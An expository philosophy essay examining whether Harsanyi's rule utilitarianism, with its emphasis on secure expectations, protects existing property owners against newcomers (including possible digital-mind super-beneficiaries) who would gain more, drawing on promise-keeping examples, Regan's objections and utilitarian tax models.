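# Harsanyi's Rule Utilitarianism, Secure Expectations and the Protection of Existing Property

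## The question: existing property and newcomers who would gain more from it

Rule utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if it follows the best moral rules, which are those that would make people's lives go best on average if all morally motivated people followed them. John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize for work in game theory, was one of the theory's main defenders, and much of his defence concerns security. Harsanyi thought that people do better where they can count on promises and rights, because they can then make plans and have a reason to work now for a later reward. People would lose those benefits under a moral code that let anyone override a right for a slight gain in welfare.

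Property is one of the things people count on, so the argument seems to favour existing owners. But utilitarians also want resources to go where they do the most good. These two ideas conflict when new members join a society and could benefit far more from the same land or money than its present owners do.

### Utility, holdings and newcomers

*Utility* is a numerical measure of how well off someone is. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) bases it on how fully people's informed preferences are satisfied. These are the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He excludes some preferences, including those that come from envy, resentment and malice. An owner who has arranged a life around the property therefore adds to the case for keeping it, but one who merely hates to see newcomers do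 well does not.

*Holdings* are whatever people own or have a recognised claim to when the question of redistribution arises. *Newcomers* are beings, such as immigrants and children, who join a society after its members have shared out the holdings. Some newcomers might be *super-beneficiaries*, which get far more welfare than a human does from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that conscious computer programs could one day be super-beneficiaries. They chose the term to replace "utility monster", Robert Nozick's 1974 name for an imaginary creature that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

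### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's account of moral judgement begins with a millionaire who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid official. The preference is understandable, but nobody would call it moral. Harsanyi argues that it becomes moral if the millionaire chooses between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of being in anyone's position under either. Someone who chooses this way is an *impartial observer*. The observer must also imagine having the tastes and background of the person in each position. For example, an observer who dislikes fish should not judge a fish-lover's dinner by his own tastes.

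The rest is arithmetic. In the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a society has n members, with utilities U1, U2 and so on up to Un. The observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so the expected utility of living in that society is

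W = (U1 + ... + Un)/n

which is the mean of everyone's utility. Harsanyi calls this quantity *social utility* and judges moral rules by it. Weymark (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C*, gives the result its usual name, the Impartial Observer Theorem, and describes it as a foundation for average utilitarianism in the theory of rational choice.

Many utilitarians add utilities instead of averaging them. The two methods can rank choices differently only when the choices affect how many people there are, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. If an owner has a utility of 100 and a newcomer with a utility of 40 arrives without reducing the owner's utility, the sum rises to 140 while the mean falls to 70. Harsanyi preferred the mean and thought it gave far better results in judging population policies.

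Whether to bring newcomers into existence is a separate question from what to do about property once they exist, and Shulman and Bostrom rightly keep the two apart. Someone might oppose creating super-beneficiaries because of the claims they would have on everyone else, but would still need to decide what to do about property if such beings came to exist anyway. In the cases that matter here, the newcomers already exist. The population is therefore the same however property is allocated, so average and total utility rank the outcomes the same way.

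### One owner, one newcomer and 100 units

Suppose one person owns 100 units of some resource. Each unit gives the owner 1 unit of utility and would give 10 to a newcomer who has nothing. If the owner keeps everything, the two utilities are 100 and 0, and the mean is 50. If everything goes to the newcomer, they are 0 and 1,000, and the mean is 500. Each unit transferred lowers the owner's utility by 1 and raises the newcomer's by 10, which raises the mean by 4.5, so the mean is highest when the newcomer has everything.

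Between two humans, a ratio of ten to one would usually arise because the owner has plenty and the newcomer is poor. As the newcomer grew richer, each further unit would do them less good, and the transfer would probably stop well short of the owner's last unit. A super-beneficiary can keep gaining more from each unit than the owner loses, even down to the owner's last unit, which is why the case is so hard on the owner.

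The example assumes that the 1 and the 10 are on the same scale. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they decide who in the family most needs the last of the food, and that they do it by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This method assumes that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same, after allowing for differences in taste, education and so on. The assumption is reasonable for human beings, whom Harsanyi had in mind. The figure of 10 would need some other support if the newcomer had a very different kind of mind.

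Harsanyi and the economist Amartya Sen also disagreed about what the numbers measure. Harsanyi infers the strength of people's preferences from the risks they will take. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that winning the $1,000 matters to that person at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5. Sen objected that numbers of this kind need not track how well off anybody is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, accept this and explain that if utility rises more and more slowly as well-being rises, adding up utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly off. In one of their illustrations, utility is the square root of well-being. Suppose the 1 and the 10 in the example measure well-being, and the 100 units are divided to maximize the sum of the two square roots. The owner then keeps about 9 units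 and the newcomer gets about 91. So even if Sen's objection succeeds, the owner still loses most of the property, though not all of it.

The philosopher John Rawls offers a very different answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people also choose a society without knowing their place in it, but they judge each society by the position of its worst-off member. As Harsanyi interprets this principle, it would leave the owner with about 91 units and the newcomer with 9, because both would then have a utility of about 91 and any transfer between them would leave one worse off. A newcomer who used resources more efficiently would receive even fewer units.

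Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues against this way of choosing with examples. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi would give the drug to the healthy patient because it would do "much more good". In another example, he would spend a society's spare resources on teaching higher mathematics to someone with a great gift and passion for it, rather than on training that would bring a severely disabled person only a trivial improvement.

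These examples show that Harsanyi's ethics strongly favours giving a resource to the person who would gain more from it. They do not settle what should happen to the 100 units, because the person who goes without never owns the resource in any of them. Harsanyi stresses this when he answers the complaint that such choices treat the loser merely as a means to other people's ends. He replies that the loser has "no prior property rights" in what the other person receives, and adds that even the unauthorised use of someone's property would fit the complaint only with some stretching. His case for protecting owners therefore has to rest on the benefits of secure ownership for people's welfare, since he gives little support to the idea that taking property wrongs its owner in the way that using the owner's body would.

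### Judging acts and judging rules

Act utilitarians and rule utilitarians both want the highest social utility, but they judge acts differently. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi (1985) explains that for an act utilitarian, the right act is the one that will produce the highest expected social utility in the existing situation, taking what everyone else does as given. For a rule utilitarian, the right act is the one that follows the correct rule, meaning the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations. Harsanyi illustrates the difference with a vote on an important measure that 1,000 people support and 800 are sure to oppose. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each will take the trouble to vote only if that one vote is likely to be decisive. It almost never is, so most of them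 stay home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians have to choose one policy for all 1,000 supporters, and since "everybody votes" is better than "nobody votes", they all vote and the measure passes.

An act utilitarian judges each transfer of property separately. If the owner would lose 100 units and the newcomer would gain 1,000, the transfer should go ahead unless its side effects outweigh the net gain of 900. A rule utilitarian compares general rules about holdings, such as "owners keep what they have" and "holdings go to whoever would gain most from them", and has to count the expectation and incentive effects of each rule, which are its effects on people's sense of security and their willingness to work and save. These effects reach everyone who owns anything or hopes to, including people whose property no newcomer ever takes.

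Harsanyi assumes that everybody knows the rules. Any moral theory needs public rules, since people cannot follow rules they have never heard of. Harsanyi also makes this assumption because anyone could, in principle, work out which rules would produce the most social utility. A rule utilitarian therefore cannot recommend a public rule that reassures property owners together with a secret exception for cases where seizing their property would produce more social utility. If the exception were the best policy, owners could work that out and would plan for it.

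### Protection, delay or neither

Does the value of secure expectations protect the owner permanently, postpone the transfer, or do neither? Part of the answer is the *disappointment cost*, D, which is the welfare people lose when they are deprived of what they had reason to expect to keep, beyond the loss of the thing itself. If the 100 units go to the newcomer without warning, total utility is 1,000 − D, against 100 if the owner keeps them. Leaving the units with the owner gives higher total utility only if D is more than 900, or nine times what the whole holding was worth to the owner. If each unit were worth 1.5 to the newcomer instead of 10, a D of just over 50 would be enough. So when newcomers would gain a great deal, the disappointment of the owners who actually lose something is unlikely to be enough to protect their holdings, and the case for leaving property alone has to rest mostly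 on the wider effects of the rule.

Permanent protection is justified only if the best rule would leave holdings with their owners, and with whomever the owners pass them on to, however much newcomers could do with them. This requires the harm from insecurity to outweigh the newcomers' gain under every workable method of transfer, including slow transfers that everyone has expected for decades.

Postponement is the natural answer if most of the harm comes from upsetting plans that people have already made. Under an *announced phase-out*, a rule published in advance lets present owners keep their holdings for a time and then transfers them to others. Present owners can carry on as before, and those who come after them never have reason to count on the property. But if the figures in the example are yearly, each year of delay means 900 less in total utility, and the security gained must be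 worth at least that much to justify it.

The value of secure expectations might also fail to protect the owner, so the best rule would transfer the property to the newcomers immediately. This could be because the newcomers' gain outweighs everything else, or because the owners never had good reason to expect to keep what they hold.

The right answer depends on how the transfer happens and who the newcomers are. Publicity matters because a rule can reassure or alarm only people who know about it. The same is true of a promise that has become burdensome to keep, even when no newcomer is involved. Timing also matters. A regular tax takes a share while the owner is alive and making plans, whereas Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, proposed waiting until the owner died. A one-off levy on wealth depends on surprise, since people who expect it can spend or move their money.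 Owners can also be compensated, as when the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and voted to pay the slave owners for their loss. If the newcomers are digital minds, the gain may be far greater than ten to one.

Newcomers may also need security. A newcomer who receives the 100 units becomes an owner and makes plans that depend on keeping them. If the rule always favours whoever would gain most, that newcomer would lose the units to the next arrival who could gain 20 from each.

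## A promise that has become costly: Harsanyi's main example

In Harsanyi's main example of why a utilitarian should follow rules, a person makes a promise, but circumstances change and keeping it would now do slightly more harm than good. The example involves neither newcomers nor property, but his defence of secure ownership relies on the same reasoning, which is easier to follow with only two people.

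In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) responded to the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons, who had tried to show that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. If they were right, a rule utilitarian would approve exactly the same acts as an act utilitarian, and owners would gain nothing from a switch to rule utilitarianism. Harsanyi built a mathematical model to show that the two theories differ.

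### What each theory holds fixed

People in the model choose strategies, each of which assigns an act to every situation a person might face. One strategy, for example, is to keep an appointment if you are well and stay at home if you are ill. If someone lacks the information to tell two situations apart, the strategy must assign the same act to both. A driver who cannot see round the corner, for instance, cannot have a strategy of stopping only at junctions where another car is about to appear.

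Suppose a society contains n utilitarians and m other people, who follow custom, religion or self-interest. Let s1, s2 and so on be their strategies, and let W be the social utility that results. Sowden (1983), in *The Theory of Rational Decision and the Foundations of Ethics*, sets out the two theories as two maximization problems. In simplified form, an act utilitarian, person i, has to

choose si to maximize W(s1, ..., sn+m), taking every other strategy as given

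while a rule utilitarian has to

choose one strategy s for all n utilitarians to maximize W(s, ..., s, sn+1, ..., sn+m), taking the other m strategies as given.

Act and rule utilitarians both treat the behaviour of non-utilitarians as part of the circumstances. An act utilitarian also treats the behaviour of other utilitarians this way and tries to predict it. A rule utilitarian chooses as though for all rule utilitarians at once. They must all have the same strategy because, by definition, they all follow the same rules. Strictly speaking, as Harsanyi notes in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, they choose between whole moral codes rather than single rules.

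Choosing one strategy for everyone lets rule utilitarians win the vote described earlier, with its 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents. Harsanyi calls this advantage the *coordination effect*.

He adds that the result assumes nobody uses a mixed strategy, which leaves the act partly to chance. If the supporters could use one, they could all follow the same strategy without all doing the same thing. Each might draw lots and vote with a probability of 90 percent. About 900 would then vote, the measure would almost certainly pass, and about 100 people could stay home.

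In another of Harsanyi's voting cases, which Sowden describes, the measure has 1,000 supporters and passes only if all of them vote. If the supporters are act utilitarians, they will all vote if each expects the others to, but none will vote if each expects someone to stay at home. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, because nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Rule utilitarians would reach the better outcome without having to guess what the others expect.

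Harsanyi did not think coordination was the main advantage of rule utilitarianism, though, and it has little to do with promises, because someone deciding whether to keep a promise to a friend seldom needs to coordinate with other people who have made promises. The two theories must therefore differ about promises for some other reason.

### The roof and the harvest

Traditional morality, as Harsanyi describes it, requires people to keep their promises unless this would cause excessive hardship to the person who promised, or perhaps to third parties. An act utilitarian would break a promise whenever doing so produced even slightly more social utility, counting the damage to trust. But one broken promise does very little damage to trust, because nobody can reasonably infer from it that promise breaking has become widespread.

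A numerical example shows what Harsanyi thinks this leaves out. Suppose a woman can repair her neighbour's roof in spring in return for his promise to help with her harvest in autumn. The repair would lower her utility by 6 units and raise his by 10. His help would raise her utility by 10 and would normally lower his by 5. By autumn he has hurt his back, and helping would lower his utility by 11. If he breaks the promise, he avoids a loss of 11 and she misses a gain of 10, so total utility is 1 unit higher. An act utilitarian in his position would break the promise unless the damage to trust exceeded 1 unit.

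If everybody knows in the spring that people break promises in such cases, the woman has to consider how likely her neighbour is to get hurt. If she thinks only of her own interests, the repair is worth her while only if the chance that he will help her is above 60 percent, since she gives up 6 units for a chance of gaining 10. If he has a 50 percent chance of injury, she refuses, so the roof goes on leaking and he has no reason to help with the harvest. Under a rule that he must help even when injured, she would have repaired the roof, and the two of them together would have gained 6 units on average. They lose that gain under the rule that excuses him, which was meant to save 1 unit in the years when he is injured.

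The lenient rule does harm through both its expectation effect, which includes the woman's doubts about the autumn, and its incentive effect, which includes her refusal to climb the ladder.

Nothing the neighbour does in the autumn can prevent these harms, because by then the woman has already repaired the roof or refused to. Harsanyi therefore says that a rule utilitarian considers the "noncausal logical implications" of a rule as well as the consequences of acts. If the best moral rule permits the neighbour to break the promise, the woman could have known that in spring and refused for that reason.

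Harsanyi later expressed the same idea as a game, which Riley explains in *Liberal Priorities* (2008). People first agree on a moral code, and then each pursues their own interests within its limits. Anyone comparing codes has to predict how people would behave under each, given what they would expect from one another. The woman leaves the roof alone because that is her best response to what the lenient code allows her neighbour to do, not because any code orders her to.

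### Which exceptions the best rule would contain

Harsanyi's test also determines when people may break promises. A rule utilitarian supposes that everyone knows about a proposed set of exceptions, then weighs the benefit of allowing those exceptions against the effects of people knowing in advance that they can't count on promises in those cases.

Allowing the exception may well be better. If the neighbour's chance of injury is only 10 percent, the woman will repair the roof under either rule, because a 90 percent chance of help is far more than she needs. The two of them then gain 8.5 units on average if injury excuses him and 8.4 if it does not. So the case for an exception depends on both how often people expect it to apply and how much good it does when it applies. A general rule also has to cover many bargains, and some promisees have less to gain than this woman. They will be the first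 to stop relying on promises as exceptions multiply.

Sowden sets out an argument, which he traces to the philosophers J. L. Mackie and T. L. S. Sprigge, that a rule utilitarian who admits exceptions will end up as an act utilitarian. If the supposedly best rule forbids an act that would do the most good, some feature of the case must distinguish it from the cases in which such acts do harm. Adding an exception for cases with that feature makes the rule produce more utility. Anyone who keeps improving the rule in this way will eventually permit every act that an act utilitarian would perform.

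Harsanyi answers that an exception changes how people behave before anyone uses it. If the chance of injury is 50 percent, the exception for injured neighbours seems like an improvement when we consider only the autumn, but it is disastrous when we also count the spring. The argument for making an exception works only if the exception does not change people's expectations much.

Sowden replies that some repugnant exceptions are of this kind. His example is H. J. McCloskey's sheriff, who can prevent a riot that would kill ten people, but only by having an innocent man put to death. If such a case arises once in 100,000 sentences, everybody could know that sheriffs will do this and still have almost no reason to worry. The best rule would then permit the execution, which is the kind of conclusion rule utilitarians had hoped to avoid.

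The definition of a strategy provides part of an answer, because a rule can refer only to differences that sheriffs can recognise, and sheriffs make mistakes. If they correctly identify one such emergency for every nine that they imagine, they will execute ten innocent people to save ten, so there is no net gain in lives, and the executions also cause fear. But this does not help when the exceptional cases are easy to recognise. Owners therefore remain at risk, since a rare and obvious exception could take everything from one of them without worrying the rest much.

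Sowden also objects that some exceptions do good only if few people use them, and that Harsanyi cannot allow for this because all rule utilitarians must follow the same strategy. This objection seems less serious, because a single strategy can include a lottery, as in the vote, or give different instructions to people in recognisably different positions.

### Does everybody know the rule?

All this relies on Harsanyi's assumption that everybody knows the rules, since anyone could in principle work them out. According to Sowden, Harsanyi calls this a "quasi-logical postulate" because it does not depend on anyone being told the rules.

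But the calculation is extremely hard. As Riley points out, people would have to imagine themselves in everyone else's position and predict how everyone would behave under each possible moral code. Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about other people's preferences, and he traces most moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill to different predictions about the effects of policies. Two careful people could therefore arrive at different rules. Sowden considers a rule utilitarian who knows that nobody else can work out his rule or will learn of it in any other way. The harm to expectations and incentives then disappears, so he should break promises whenever an act utilitarian would.

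Harsanyi also assumes publicity because people cannot follow rules they have never heard of, and this reason is stronger. One official may keep a secret for years, but thousands of people cannot regularly break promises without others noticing. Publicity is therefore a sensible assumption about general rules and lasting institutions. It is much less secure for a single unexpected decision, such as a surprise tax on wealth, which works only if people fail to see it coming.

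Even if the woman knows that an injury would excuse her neighbour, she may not know whether he will be injured, but she can at least estimate the chance of a bad back. If the rule instead excused him whenever staying at home would be better on balance, she would have to predict everything that might affect that balance, including how good a job someone offers him in September. Two rules that excuse people equally often can therefore cause different amounts of insecurity, and the one with clear conditions will usually cause less.

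### Feeling safe and acting on it

Harsanyi values security both as a feeling and for what people do when they have it. Riley explains that Harsanyi later divided expectation effects into incentive effects and *assurance effects*. Assurance effects include the security that owners get from their property.

Harsanyi's argument about promises depends mainly on the useful conduct they encourage. In the roof example, a 50 percent chance of injury leads the woman not to do the repair, and the pair loses 6 units as a result. Her feelings matter most when the rules produce nearly equal utility. With a 10 percent chance, the lenient rule is ahead by only 0.1 units, and a summer of mild worry about the harvest might outweigh that. Small worries could also add up if everyone had them about every promise, which seems to be what Harsanyi means by a general feeling of insecurity. But he doesn't estimate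 the size of this effect, whereas the loss of useful services follows from the structure of the bargain.

The argument from conduct applies only to people who put their own interests first to some extent, which Riley says Harsanyi accepts. A perfect act utilitarian in the woman's place would repair the roof without any promise, because the repair costs 6 and gives 10. Such a person would also work and save as much as social utility required without owning the proceeds. Harsanyi is designing rules for people who will not do this, and he thinks that forcing them to try would put a heavy psychological burden on them.

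### Damon's hangover

The American legal philosopher Donald Regan thought Harsanyi had misunderstood how promises work. In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch at a Greek restaurant on Monday. On Monday Damon wakes up late with a hangover that is not terrible but makes the thought of lunch unappealing. He telephones Pythias, gets no answer, and goes back to bed.

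Regan thinks that Damon is justified and that Pythias would agree. This is awkward for Harsanyi, who wrote that common sense excuses people only in rare cases, when keeping the promise would cause extreme hardship or the other person would lose very little. Damon's hangover is not an extreme hardship, so he can be excused only if Pythias loses very little. But if a wasted trip to a restaurant counts as very little, people will have an excuse for breaking promises quite often. Harsanyi could weigh the two people's losses against each other, with a presumption in favour of keeping the promise. Regan agrees that this would come closer to common sense, but it would still not make justified promise breaking rare. People take some promises more seriously than others, and saying "I promise" usually makes an agreement more binding.

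This is a good objection to Harsanyi's account of common sense, but a weaker one to his test. A rule utilitarian can have one rule for lunch plans and another for loans. If friends would still make plans when a hangover was an accepted excuse for breaking them, the best rule would allow that excuse.

Regan's more important claim is that Pythias can rely on Damon even if both of them are act utilitarians. Pythias cannot be certain that Damon will come, or even 99 percent sure. What he needs to know is whether to go to the restaurant himself, and Regan thinks that a probability of about 50 percent, or even somewhat less, would be enough. The exact figure depends on the stakes. If lunch with Damon would give Pythias b units of utility and a wasted trip would cost him c, he should go when the probability that Damon will come is greater than

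c/(b + c).

This is one half if b and c are equal, and one quarter if the benefit of lunch is three times the loss from a wasted trip. Pythias would stay at home only if Damon had hangovers very often.

Regan concedes that Pythias may look forward to lunch a little less than he would if Damon kept promises strictly. He thinks the advantages of breaking promises when this does more good will probably outweigh that loss. So he accepts that people would feel slightly less secure but denies that they would behave much differently. He is right to challenge Harsanyi on behavior, since Harsanyi's case rests mostly on it.

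It is still unclear why Pythias should expect Damon at all. Damon will go because he expects Pythias, who will go because he expects Damon, and so on. D. H. Hodgson raised a similar difficulty for act utilitarians in 1967. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains it, the expectations that would give them a reason to keep agreements presuppose that they can keep agreements, which is what is in doubt. Regan answers that there are two stable patterns, as there were in the vote that needed all 1,000 supporters. Without an agreement, each friend expects the other at the restaurant only as often as the other would go anyway, so neither makes a special trip. After an agreement, each expects the other, so going is the best thing for each to do. Whether a group of act utilitarians can move from one pattern to the other by exchanging words is an empirical question, and Regan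 sees no logical reason why not.

That seems right for two friends who know each other well. Harsanyi's reply to Regan, *On preferences, promises, and the coordination problem* (1985), returns to the point that a single act has very little effect on people's expectations. Pythias's confidence comes mainly from the agreement and from what he knows of Damon, and one missed lunch need not change either.

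### Loans and strangers

People who lend money need far more than a 50 percent chance that the borrower will keep the promise. Suppose a lender gives a borrower $100 for a promise of $105 in a year, and loses it all if the borrower defaults. The lender stands to gain $5 or lose $100, so the loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 100/105, or about 95 percent. Complicated plans can also require each promise to be very reliable. If a builder needs ten suppliers to deliver on time, and each does so 90 percent of the time independently of the others, all ten will be on time only about 35 percent of the time.

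Regan recognises that commercial promises are different, but he doesn't blame act utilitarianism for the difficulty. Damon's bank, unlike Pythias, doesn't know what kind of person Damon is, and if he hardly ever broke a promise, the bank wouldn't know that either. Businesses rely on a stranger's promise because the stranger deals with them repeatedly and wants to keep a good reputation, because businesses share information about their customers, or because a court will enforce the promise. All of these reasons can apply when the stranger is an act utilitarian.

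Regan admits that if a society distributes wealth in a way that utilitarians would not approve of, a highly moral act utilitarian might sometimes obtain money or goods from their owners with a promise he never intended to keep. Regan thinks this would not happen often, because others would soon stop believing such people's promises.

Regan's appeal to the courts comes close to conceding Harsanyi's point. He says that an act utilitarian can be bound by, and can sometimes support, laws that do not excuse people whenever breaking a promise would do more good. But then lenders are relying on a public rule that is stricter than act utilitarianism, as Harsanyi recommends, though the rule is legal rather than moral. Judges must also apply the rule, and a judge who decided each case as an act utilitarian would be tempted to excuse every debtor who needed the money more than the lender did. Lenders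 would learn to expect this. Regan himself observes that the law could not function unless most people obeyed it, and that penalties only deter the rest.

### Telling who follows the rule

Harsanyi calls the n utilitarians in his model "flexible" agents, because they adjust their strategy together, and calls everyone else "rigid". Regan's last objection is that Harsanyi assumes people know who is flexible and who is rigid. The best joint strategy may depend on how many flexible agents there are, and they are hard to identify. A sensible and kind person can still be an act utilitarian or follow a religious code, and a rule utilitarian cannot count on such a person to join in choosing the best common strategy.

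People who are told to follow rule utilitarianism must therefore also be told to find out first who else is following it. But the others have to do this too, so the full instruction becomes "find out who else is following this instruction, and then act with them", which refers to itself. Regan (1980) had already addressed this problem in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. He defends a theory on which people first identify those who are willing and able to co-operate and then do their part in the best plan for that group, and he argues at length that such instructions need not be circular.

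According to *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a later discussion of the book, rule theories can easily fail when only one person follows them, because doing one's part in a plan may be useless or harmful if nobody else does theirs. Harsanyi's model avoids the crudest form of this failure because it takes the behaviour of non-followers as given. If n is 1, the two maximization problems above are therefore the same.

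But a lone follower also does little to make other people feel secure. Suppose half of the woman's neighbours keep every promise and the other half keep one in ten. If she can't tell which kind a neighbour is, the chance that he will help her is 55 percent, below the 60 percent she needs. She leaves the roof alone, even if this neighbour would have kept his promise.

In an interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond (*John C. Harsanyi*, 2001), Harsanyi accepted that many people would follow another moral code, or none, even if utilitarianism became the leading philosophy. He said that predicting how well a moral code would work would require estimating how likely people are to be of each type. This is a sensible way to compare codes for a mixed society, and it means that the benefits of a rule depend on how many people follow it and whether others can recognise those who do.

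### From promises to holdings

These objections weaken Harsanyi's test less than they weaken his belief that the best rule would have only rare exceptions. Friends can make plans under a fairly lenient rule. The case for a strict rule is strongest when people risk a lot for a small gain, deal with strangers, or make plans that depend on many others. Owning a house or a business usually involves all of these. Harsanyi later defended property rights by their effects on incentives and security.

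However, nobody in particular has promised the owner anything. A promise specifies who must do what and by when, whereas what owners can expect depends largely on the public rules. If the law has always said that land returns to the community after thirty years, a buyer will not plan to keep it for forty. So an owner can't show that the rules ought to protect holdings for ever just by pointing out that people expect to keep them, since people would have expected something else under different rules. Harsanyi's test requires us to compare what people would expect, and how they would behave, under each possible rule.

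The missing promise may matter less if promises are valuable only for the assurance they give. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, argues that on the most plausible utilitarian account, people would be obliged to make a promise whenever keeping it would do the most good. He presents this as a problem for utilitarians, but the same reasoning can be applied to property. Even if a utilitarian government has never promised anything, it ought to assure owners that they can keep what they have if this would do enough good, but not if it would do more harm than good.

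The source of the holding also matters. The woman repairs the roof only because she expects something in return. A rule that protects savings can similarly encourage people to save, but land exists whoever owns it. Harsanyi's argument rests mostly on encouraging useful conduct, so it supports stronger protection for what people would not have made or saved without secure rights than for what would have existed anyway.

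The burden of keeping a promise also usually falls on the person who made it, who often received something in exchange. The man with the bad back, for example, has had his roof repaired. When a society protects holdings, part of the burden falls on newcomers who agreed to nothing and have received nothing from the owners. They may benefit later if they acquire property of their own, but in the meantime they go without.

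Finally, the gain from breaking the promise in Harsanyi's example is slight. In the earlier example of the 100 units, moving the property to the newcomer produces a net gain of 900 before anyone counts the effects on security. A rule strict enough to prevent people from breaking promises for a gain of 1 might still allow an exception for a gain of 900. Even the traditional morality that Harsanyi describes may excuse people from keeping promises when doing so would cause excessive hardship to third persons, and the newcomers could reasonably claim to face such hardship.

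## Taxing the well-off: what Harsanyi said about rights and redistribution

Harsanyi wrote about taxes, inequality and when a society may override people's rights, and these remarks show how much protection he thought owners should have. He never discussed newcomers who could gain ten times as much from property as its owners do.

In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi treats equal consideration of everyone's interests as the only kind of equality valuable in itself. He sees economic equality as useful because an extra dollar usually does less good for someone who already has plenty. *The Equality Objection*, an introductory article on utilitarian ethics, draws the usual conclusion that moving resources from rich to poor can often increase overall well-being.

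Equal consideration also means the interests of the rich count. Harsanyi complained that Rawls's principle discriminates against people "merely because they happen to be rich". A tax on a millionaire does some harm, and a utilitarian has to subtract that harm from the good the money does elsewhere.

Harsanyi favoured moderate redistribution. In his late comments on Rawls, which appear in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), he thought it inhumane to abolish every government programme that uses taxes to relieve poverty, as Nozick's views would require. He also thought Rawls's principle would require enough redistribution to disrupt the economy and perhaps even start a civil war. He wanted society to reward achievement without creating needless inequality, and believed it could do so with significantly smaller inequalities than existed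 at the time.

The volume's editors are less worried about Rawls's principle. Economists have often used it to work out the best taxes without getting extreme results, because the rich earn less when taxes are too high, which leaves less money to redistribute.

### How incentives limit taxes

Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), which reprints Harsanyi's 1977 essay, also contains a paper by the economist James Mirrlees on how a utilitarian would choose taxes. In his model, people's utility depends on their after-tax income and on how much they work, which they decide once they know the taxes. The government looks for the taxes and subsidies that produce the highest total utility, given how people will respond and how much the economy will produce.

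Here is a very simple version. A high earner gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of money she keeps, and the effort of earning y units costs her y²/200 units of utility. If the tax rate is t, she works until the effort of earning one more unit outweighs the share she keeps, so she earns 100(1 − t). The government collects

100t(1 − t).

The tax she pays is highest at a rate of 50 percent, when she earns 50 units and pays 25. At 90 percent she earns 10 and pays 9.

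Suppose each unit of revenue gives g units of utility to whoever receives it. Counting the earner's own utility, which is 50(1 − t)² after subtracting her effort, the best tax rate is

t = (g − 1)/(2g − 1)

whenever g is more than 1. This comes to 25 percent if g is 1.5, 40 percent if g is 3, and about 47 percent if g is 10.

Harsanyi makes a similar point without algebra. If a study based on Rawls's principle found that the top income tax rate should be 50 percent, he says, a utilitarian could infer that the best rate was no higher than that and probably a little lower. Under Rawls's principle, only what the worst-off receive matters, while a utilitarian also counts what high earners lose.

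In the example, the best tax rate stays below 50 percent however large g is. A rate above 50 percent would raise less revenue, so even a recipient who gains a thousand times as much from each unit would lose out. Incentives can therefore protect a large part of an owner's income from a newcomer with an enormous capacity for welfare. The limit depends on how strongly people respond to taxes.

But this protection covers only what the owner still has to produce. If she owns 100 units of land, a tax doesn't reduce how much land there is. If we ignore the effects on security, the best tax on the land would be 100 percent whenever g is more than 1.

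Harsanyi's views on merit also favour earned income. Against Rawls, he argues that people deserve credit for developing their talents and using them for the common benefit, even though they were lucky to be born with those talents. He thinks justice requires society to reward such people. This gives a surgeon a better claim to her salary than to a field she inherited. But Harsanyi supports his view partly by arguing that excellence can't flourish in a society that denies that excellence deserves any reward, so the argument again depends largely on encouraging people to do useful things.

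### Rights that include a tax

Harsanyi's support for redistribution may seem inconsistent with his defence of rights. In the 1977 essay, he says that people must not infringe rights for the sake of immediate social utility, except perhaps in "some very rare and very special cases", but governments tax people every year.

The two views are consistent if the tax is part of the property right. When someone takes a job knowing that the government will tax 40 percent of her pay, she never has a right to keep all of it. The government would infringe her right if it then took the other 60 percent because a hospital needed the money more. Riley makes the same point about Harsanyi's theory. If the best moral code includes a duty to redistribute wealth to the needy in some circumstances, then in those circumstances the needy have a right to that wealth that overrides the owner's.

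Harsanyi's remark about rare exceptions therefore concerns how reliable rights should be and leaves open how much they should cover. A rule that lets owners keep half of what they have can be just as reliable as one that lets them keep everything. Harsanyi firmly rules out deciding each case separately, which he thought would destroy rights altogether. His *Game and Decision Theoretic Models in Ethics* (1992), which Riley quotes, says that people committed to the best code will not violate each other's rights even "in order to increase social utility".

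In the same work, Harsanyi says that property rights encourage work and saving, and also give owners "some financial security" and some independence from other people's good will. He adds that widespread ownership makes society more stable and protects personal and political freedom.

These reasons support widespread ownership more strongly than they support large holdings for a few people. If an owner has 100 units and 30 are enough to support her through illness and old age, the other 70 add much less to her security. A newcomer with nothing might become far more secure and independent with those 70 units. The benefits of widespread ownership could also be a reason to give newcomers a share, if they can take part in society as owners do.

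### How large a gain could override a right?

Harsanyi gives no figure for this, but he thinks the size of the gain matters. In his critique of Rawls, he considers poor countries where economic growth may require a powerful government and perhaps some limits on civil liberties. He thinks enough development could justify a slight restriction, but he does not think this excuses the complete suppression of civil liberties by the dictatorships of his time.

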